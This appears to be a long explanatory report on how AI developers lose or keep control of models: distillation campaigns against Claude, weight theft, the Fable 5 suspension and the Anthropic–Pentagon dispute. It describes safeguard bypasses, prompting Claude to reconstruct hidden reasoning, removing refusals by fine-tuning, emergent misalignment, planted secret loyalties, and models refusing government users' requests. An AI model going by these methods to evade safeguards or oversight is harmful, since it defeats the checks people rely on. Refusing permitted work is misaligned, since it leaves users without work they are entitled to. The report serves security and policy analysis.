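A developer that distils its own model has more information to use than an outsider, because it has the teacher's probability for every possible next token. If the teacher gives "retry" 70%, "stop" 25% and "wait" 5%, the student can learn all three numbers from one example. An outsider usually receives only the word "retry" and would have to ask the same question many times to estimate the probabilities.

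A teacher can also grade the student's attempts at a task, and training then reinforces those that score well. The student learns from its own attempts instead of copying the teacher's answers.

Distillation is a standard technique that AI companies use to turn their large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. According to 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained small models on answers from its R1 model, published their weights and allowed others to distil R1 as well. Jacob Klein, who leads threat research at Anthropic, has said that Anthropic also uses distillation to improve its models. Klein objects to distilling a model without its owner's permission.

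### What the copy lacks

The student has its own weights, often fewer than the teacher has. It learns the teacher's behaviour mainly on the kinds of prompts the company sent, so a hundred thousand bug fixes would teach it little about chemistry. If the teacher's answers rely on facts the student never learned, the student may copy their confident tone without the knowledge.

The student may not inherit the teacher's safeguards either. Some are separate programs that the provider runs around the model, such as filters for dangerous requests, and the student never receives those. Others are behaviors trained into the weights, such as refusing to help with a weapon. The student would learn to refuse only if the saved answers included refusals, and a company collecting useful answers has good reason to delete the refusals.

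Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) concludes that models distilled without permission are "unlikely to retain" the original model's safeguards. This is plausible, but Anthropic did not report testing the finished models. The developer of a distilled model can also train it to follow new limits. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

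Subliminal learning, described earlier, is probably not a concern here, because a rival's student model starts from different weights than the teacher. The student could still learn bad behavior that is visible in the teacher's answers.

A trained student model runs without its teacher, so the teacher's provider can't switch it off. But the student doesn't improve when the teacher does. To keep up, the student's developer needs answers from each new teacher model, which gives the provider another chance to notice the copying.

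### What 16 million exchanges look like from the provider's side

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
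| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Coding, use of tools and computers, images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding, use and coordination of tools |

The more than 16 million exchanges average roughly 670 per account. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over a month this would be about 22 a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. A limit low enough to stop such an account would therefore also stop many ordinary customers.

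Some accounts were much busier than average. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of the about 24,000 accounts. If it used 500, each made about 6,800 exchanges, ten times the average, and the other 23,500 made about 560 each. A limit on exchanges per account might have caught some of Moonshot's accounts but would have missed most of the traffic.

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. A single request for careful data analysis is unremarkable, but Anthropic saw variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace the DeepSeek campaign to particular researchers there, and that metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

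Closing accounts did not stop the distillation, because the resellers opened new ones. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

DeepSeek also tried to obtain the reasoning that ordinary answers leave out. It prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. These steps may not match how Claude reached the answer, but a student model can still learn from them if they are sound.

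OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

### The US advisory and the Chinese denials

The US government took up the accusations in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned federal agencies about "industrial-scale campaigns" against American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. He also argued that companies relying on distillation should have little confidence in the resulting models. In July, he accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3.

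On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

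The agencies describe companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. When a provider blocks one route to a model, the companies' software switches automatically to another. The companies also check the quality of the answers to find out whether the provider is deliberately making them worse.

Two days later, Anthropic published another report, in which it accused Moonshot of secretly passing some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, 林 reports, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account. One customer, an engineer at a large state-owned Chinese company, had unknowingly exposed several companies' internal code and working passwords to Anthropic.

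Passing on a request doesn't give Moonshot a copy of Claude, and Anthropic can stop it by closing the accounts. But Anthropic says Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges and used Claude's reasoning for training. Moonshot's total from May to July was more than 23 million exchanges, according to 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026). DeepSeek's was 12.1 million in 14 days of July, about 80 times the total that Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to a request sent outside office hours. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot at the end of September.

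China's government rejected the advisory. A foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry also describes distillation as common practice and says some US companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. This defense of distillation is not a denial that Chinese companies used it on American models.

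Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, object that the agencies provided no evidence. Anthropic has described the kinds of evidence it used, but outsiders can't check its conclusions without the account records. The company also sells a competing product, and it says the accusations support the limits on chip exports to China that it campaigns for. Still, three US companies reported the same behaviour, and large-scale distillation probably took place.

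### How much the copying contributed

There is much weaker evidence about how much of the quality of Chinese models is due to distillation. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the distillation that it is the core of the companies' strategy. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled answers and compare the results, but only the Chinese companies could easily do that.

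If each of the 16 million exchanges in the February report contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens. Leading models train on more than 10 trillion, so the exchanges would equal less than 0.2 per cent of a leading model's training text. That is too little to replace the general training that gives a model most of its knowledge.

Fine-tuning needs far less data. DeepSeek fine-tuned its small versions of R1 on about 800,000 examples. By that standard, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were more than enough to teach a model a great deal about coding and using tools, while DeepSeek's 150,000 in the same report seems small. Distillation probably contributed most to these later stages of training.

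Fable 5 became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, answered the July accusation by joking that training a new model in that time would be a world record. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes the reply and reports that several AI experts saw no evidence for the accusation. The dates rule out a model built mainly on Fable 5, but not a final round of fine-tuning, which can take days.

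The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January 2025, so those two models could have helped only with later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence.

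The agencies also argue that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that DeepSeek itself said the figure covered only the final training run and not the research before it. They cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The gap between $5.6 million and the real cost would therefore be large even if DeepSeek had distilled nothing.

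Some of Shen's experts also argue that distillation is not theft of intellectual property, since an AI model's answers are not protected by copyright. The US Copyright Office takes the same view of purely AI-generated material. Anthropic relies instead on its terms of service, which are hard to enforce against a company that signed up under a false name in another country. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that artists, authors and publishers are suing US AI companies for training on their work without permission.

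### What a provider can do about distillation

The US agencies recommend three defences. Providers should look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately reach their maximum usage. They should share what they find with other providers, cloud companies and resellers. They should also subtly change their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training.

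The last of these could harm honest customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95% of those but flags 1% of the honest accounts. It would flag 22,800 distillers and 99,760 honest customers, so more than four out of five people who get worse answers would have done nothing wrong. Comparing accounts with each other, as Anthropic did, helps reduce false alarms.

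### Stealing the weights

A thief who has a model's weights does not need to train a student model. The stolen model has every ability of the original, including any that a distiller would not have thought to ask about. With enough chips and the software to run it, the thief can start using it almost at once, and the provider cannot cut off access by closing an account. The weights do not include the provider's external filters, and the thief can fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests.

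The size of the weights is one of the few things that makes them easier to protect. A model with a trillion parameters, as engineers call the individual weights, takes up a terabyte if each one occupies a byte. That is 8 trillion bits, so a connection that carries a gigabit per second needs 8,000 seconds to send it, or about 2.2 hours. By comparison, the source code of Claude Code would take a fraction of a second. If a company limits how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights, copying them over the network takes much longer:

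| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

Low limits on outgoing data are realistic because a model's answers are small. Suppose a group of machines writes 10,000 tokens per second for its customers. At about four bytes per token, this is a third of a megabit per second. A limit of 1 megabit per second would leave plenty of room for the answers, and the company would have months to notice that other data was leaving.

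The limit has to apply everywhere the company keeps a copy, including backups and machines that researchers use for experiments. It doesn't stop someone from carrying away a storage device, and it doesn't stop distillation. At the same four bytes per token, 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens come to only 64 gigabytes, and the provider sends them out as part of its normal service.

### RAND's five security levels

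The best-known framework for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a company could probably keep out. The 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applies the same five levels to research knowledge:

| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop | Main measures for protecting research knowledge |
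|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Normal good practice in the industry |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders | Classifying documents, monitoring for insider threats, separate networks, checks on suppliers |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking groups | Isolated and shielded buildings, government-standard vetting, limits on travel and communication |
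| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | Even stricter versions of the measures at level 4 |

The levels describe what it would take to stop a given attacker, and a company has to decide for itself which attackers to plan for. It could protect its weights at level 4 and its research at level 2, for example, if it thought thieves were more interested in the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures at the top two levels may be impossible without a government's help.

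An attacker can break into a network, get physical access to machines, tamper with a supplier's product, or recruit, deceive or threaten an employee. Employees can also give information away by accident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of obtaining research knowledge. The experts they consulted rated attacks through people as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to states. Only 20 experts took part, and they gave yes-or-no ratings, so the results are informed opinion and don't measure how often such attacks succeed.

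### Research knowledge that may be worth as much as the weights

The 2026 report is about what RAND calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include better ways to clean training data, fine-tune a finished model or make it run faster.

A leading company's unpublished methods are valuable because they save computing. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Over a year, that is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. At that rate, a thief who obtained a year's worth of unpublished methods could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the chips. The thief would also not have to run the experiments that led to the methods.

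Someone who steals a model's weights gets one model, which becomes outdated, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Someone who stole it before publication could have made every later language model much more useful, even though the theft would not have given them a working model.

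A thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen method. A small criminal group might therefore get more from the weights, while a large rival developer that already has those resources might prefer the methods. Someone who has the weights can also work out some of the methods behind them.

Methods are harder to guard than weights because many of them are small and exist in many places. A single method may be written in code, design documents and chat messages, and everyone who worked on it may know it. According to the experts RAND consulted, even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Rivals can also learn some methods from a released product. For instance, once OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before answering, rivals knew this approach worked.

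RAND's main recommendation is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. This slows research, because researchers make progress partly by sharing results, and the slowdown grows with each level. If a company's coding agents write most of its code, dividing the knowledge among employees achieves little unless the company also restricts its agents, because an agent that can search the whole code base can read many of the company's methods in one session.

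### The Google engineer

In the best-documented theft of AI secrets, Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He was negotiating at the time to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and later founded another company, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said Ding told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

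The government identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets about Google's chips and the supercomputers it builds from them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. The documents described how to build the machines that train models, and the case did not concern any model's weights. A limit on outgoing data would not have prevented the theft, because a few thousand pages take up very little space.

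In January 2026, a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the trade-secret convictions stand. Ding did leave with the files, though Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

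Ding could have received up to ten years on each trade-secret count. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one year minus a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing.

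In October, the US government barred Americans from buying significant stakes in Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor, as part of sanctions against them. Some reports, including China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), still described Ding as convicted of espionage, although the judge had overturned those convictions two months earlier.

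### Whether anyone has stolen a leading model's weights

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of weights from a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. The American accusations of 2026 are about copying models through their answers, and the Ding case was about the theft of documents.

Weights have leaked from people who had permission to hold them. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's first Llama models online about a week after Meta started sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. None of these models was among the most capable of its time.

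In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems that held its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, which learned of the theft when *The New York Times* reported it in July 2024.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the company may never notice. If it does, it may have commercial or security reasons to keep quiet.

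## What a developer gives up by handing a model over

A developer may also choose to put its model on someone else's computers. Developers sell access through cloud companies, deliver copies to government agencies and publish weights for anyone to download. Each of these gives someone else part of the control over the model. The developer usually can no longer see what people do with the model either, so it may not know when it has a reason to intervene.

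### Four ways to provide a model

Suppose a developer has a new model and four interested customers. A small company is happy to use it over the internet. A bank wants to access it through the cloud company that already stores its data. A defence ministry wants a copy on its own isolated network, and a university wants the weights so that its researchers can study how the model works internally.

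| | Hosted model | Run by a cloud partner | Licensed copy | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can run it | The developer | The cloud company, the developer or both | The customer | Anyone with enough hardware |
| Who can change it | The developer | The developer makes new versions; the cloud company may install them | The customer, if it can open the files | Anyone |
| Who can watch its use | The developer | Whoever manages the machines, and others if the contract allows | The customer | Each user, for their own copy only |
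| Who can stop it | The developer | Whoever manages the machines | The customer | Nobody, for all copies |

The cloud column covers several setups that may look the same to the bank. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* distinguishes between "Anthropic managed" and "Google managed" versions of its models on Google Cloud. Anthropic can presumably switch the model off itself if it manages the service. If Google manages it, Anthropic probably has to ask Google to do so, and their contract determines whether Google must agree.

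Some hosted services let customers fine-tune a model. The provider still runs the training, so it can inspect the data and test the result before anyone uses it. It can't do either when the ministry or the university fine-tunes its own copy.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the same day it gave a small group of cyberdefence organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued it using national security export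 controls. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed the order, which was the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

The order concerned only foreigners, but Anthropic cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic says the model had been available to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's older models stayed online.

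The government did not explain the security concern in detail in its letter. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an obvious interest in getting its product back.

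Anthropic trained a new classifier, a separate program that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Anthropic had to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft separately.

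The episode shows how much control a provider keeps over a model it hosts. Anthropic could withdraw the model from everyone within hours, then add a safeguard for everyone when it restored access. A government with authority over the provider can use that control without holding a copy of the weights. In practice, the order affected both who could use the model and how it changed, since Anthropic altered the safeguards before the government lifted the controls.

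The order could also have slowed work on Anthropic's next models, because it barred some of the company's staff from using its best current ones. A customer whose self-improvement loop ran on Fable 5 would have had to switch models or wait.

Anthropic complied but objected that one narrow way around a model's safeguards was no reason to recall it, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. In the government's favour, a mistaken suspension can be reversed, while a serious cyberattack can't. That argument is stronger for a pause of a few days than for one of nearly three weeks, and it doesn't explain why the letter gave so little detail.

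The power to withdraw a model also applied only to Anthropic's own models. Moonshot has generally published the weights of its Kimi models, and an export order cannot remove files people have already downloaded.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

The US military received Claude under a different arrangement, which became the subject of two lawsuits in 2026. Since March 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using special models called Claude Gov on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic supplied the model to the department or one of its main contractors and had no technical role after that.

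According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down Claude Gov after delivery, or see what people asked it. A built-in monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. The model also didn't change on its own. Updating it meant training a replacement, and the cloud companies and the department tested each replacement before approving it for use.

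Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court calls these terms "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. Anthropic would have learned that an official had broken them only if somebody told it. Even then, US law generally lets a company claim money from the government for a broken contract but not get a court order forcing it to comply. A contractor between Anthropic and the government would be easier to sue, provided Anthropic could show what had happened on a classified system.

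### How the dispute began

In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. The company said AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

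The department held that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had proposed at a December meeting that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but an officer might see it as having to ask a company for permission during an operation. MeriTalk reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later said more broadly that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

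Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat treats the company as a danger to national security, while the second treats it as essential to national security. In a post that afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Anthropic was still to serve the department for up to six months while the department switched to other suppliers.

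Negotiations continued for several days. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

### Two courts, two answers

In a memorandum, Michael had justified the label partly by arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during a military operation. In court, Anthropic presented evidence that it could not do this, and the government didn't rebut it. The government then relied instead on the concern that Anthropic might secretly alter a model's behaviour before delivering it.

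Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco rejected this on 27 August. She found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models, and no explanation in the record of why the department's own tests would fail to reveal hidden behaviour. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public, and struck down the label under one procurement law, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

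The concern is technically reasonable, because in the secret-loyalty experiments described earlier, five standard audits failed to find a planted loyalty when the auditor didn't know whom it favoured. But the concern applies to every model whose training the buyer can't inspect, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In the government's view, Anthropic was different because the government could no longer trust the company.

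Hegseth had also applied the label under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that label by two votes to one on 25 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority relied partly on the limits Anthropic trains or builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. The majority found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation.

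Lin had considered one refusal of this kind. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The case is weak evidence about Claude Gov, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which has more restrictions, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Still, the majority had identified a kind of influence that survives delivery. A developer's training shapes how a copy responds even when the developer has no access to it, so a refusal trained into the weights works even on an isolated network.

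Because the rulings concern different laws, both can stand for now. Anthropic remains shut out of military systems, while Lin's ruling protects its other government and commercial work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It argues that the decision leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because the court had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

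Anthropic's bargaining power came from its ability to refuse the next contract. It refused to sign one without its two prohibitions, risking billions of dollars in lost revenue by its own estimate. Its existing terms gave it no way to check how the military was using the copies it had delivered, and the government decided how long those copies would keep running.

### Why open release can't be undone

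In that dispute, Anthropic at least knew who had its model, which a developer that publishes weights usually doesn't. Suppose 100,000 people download a model, and the developer later discovers that it can give dangerous help. The developer asks everyone to delete their copies, and 99.9% of them do. The remaining 100 copies work as well as before, and anyone who has one can make more. The people who refuse may be the ones the developer worried about most.

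The developer can publish a safer version, but can't make anyone switch to it. When someone found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could add a classifier for every user at once. With an open-weight model, each person who runs it decides whether to use a classifier.

Many developers release their weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. To enforce it, a developer has to learn of a violation, identify who is responsible, and find a court with power over them. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised but had no practical way to stop it.

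A licence works better against a large company that sells its products openly, because it has assets and a reputation to lose. Meta's licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Few companies are that large, and Meta could easily have found and sued any of them. Someone who runs a copy at home under a false name has little reason to obey the licence. The same is true of anyone who trained a copy on a model's answers or stole its weights, since they never agreed to a licence.

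A developer that keeps its model hosted can still publish the weights later, but it can't take them back once they are public. This is a good reason to wait if the risks are uncertain, though a weaker one if similar weights are already public.

### What fine-tuning does to safeguards

Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights can fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could undo much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could weaken it somewhat, so a customer may damage the safeguards by accident.

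Later studies found side effects that are harder to foresee. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The 2026 experiments by Clarke and colleagues, described earlier, found a similar effect in a small open-weight model trained on examples of cheating. This is a particular concern for people who adapt a model to write code, because they may judge the result only by its programming scores.

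Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Many early attempts changed a finished model so that further training would be less effective. Qi, Wei and colleagues retested two such defences in a 2025 conference paper, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and found that small changes to the test made the defences fail. They warned that a defence can easily look more durable than it is, because its inventors have tried only some of the possible attacks.

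Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. A model that has learned to refuse still has the knowledge, so further training only has to change whether it answers, whereas a model that never had the knowledge has to be taught it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences could, and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks.

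The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering may also suit biology better than computer security. A developer can remove specialised texts about pathogens without making a model much worse at most jobs, but finding a security hole takes much the same knowledge as fixing one, so removing that knowledge would probably make the model a worse coding agent.

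Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous they could become through fine-tuning, which it couldn't prevent after release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, in which researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting models were still weaker than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, they may have been slightly more capable than other open-weight models of the time.

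This is a sensible test for a decision that can't be reversed, because it assumes that the safeguards will fail. But OpenAI could use only the training methods it had in 2025. People who downloaded the weights can apply any better method invented later, or put the model in a better harness, which helped several models in the transfer tests described earlier.

### The case for open release

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* states the main objection to open weights in its title. But much of the evidence of these weaknesses exists because researchers could download models. Lamerton and Roger needed weights to plant a secret loyalty and then look for it, and Clarke and colleagues needed them to show that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Engels and Nanda were able to trace some of Gemini's traits partly by comparing it with Olmo,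 whose training process is public. Outsiders who want to study a leading hosted model depend on its provider for access. Even METR, which Anthropic invited in, could not publish much of its most informative evidence.

Open weights also help competition. Any company with the hardware can offer an open-weight model as a service, so customers can choose between hosts and the developer can't dictate the price. A small firm can adapt such a model to its own work without paying to train one from scratch.

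The events of 2026 strengthened the argument against depending on one provider. Hospitals, software companies and foreign governments that relied on Fable 5 lost it on a Friday evening over a dispute they had no part in. People running an open-weight model on their own machines would not have been affected. The military also has reason to value this independence, since its lawyers argued that a supplier's choices could endanger an operation. It could fine-tune an open-weight model to remove unwanted refusals without the developer's consent. However, it would have to do its own security testing, and those weights could also contain hidden behaviour.

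Some defenders of open release, including Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), argue that a fair assessment should count only the risk a release adds. If a criminal can already get the same help from a search engine or an older model, one more release adds little risk. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar view in July 2024, when it recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet. Both judgements are more than two years old, and the additional risk grows when an open-weight model can do something dangerous that no earlier model could.

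It therefore matters how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, by about six. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) looked only at cybersecurity. The larger gap there suggests that general benchmarks may understate how far open-weight models trail at some of the most dangerous tasks.

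On these figures, keeping a model hosted delays the spread of its abilities by three to seven months. After that, people can download something comparable, and neither the original developer nor its government can withdraw it. During the delay, companies could use the hosted model to find and fix vulnerabilities in their software before attackers have an equally capable model of their own. Anthropic was trying to do roughly this when it gave Mythos 5 to defenders.

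## What can still be done once a copy runs elsewhere

If a group obtains a leading model's weights through theft or a leak, the developer's remaining options depend partly on what the group can do with the weights. Running a model takes far fewer resources than building its successor.

### What the holder of a copy needs

An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a group that wants to run a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them and would probably use 16, in two standard servers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that price, renting 16 for a year costs about $350,000 to $560,000. Smaller models are much cheaper to run, and some in the paper's tests needed only one A100, an older chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

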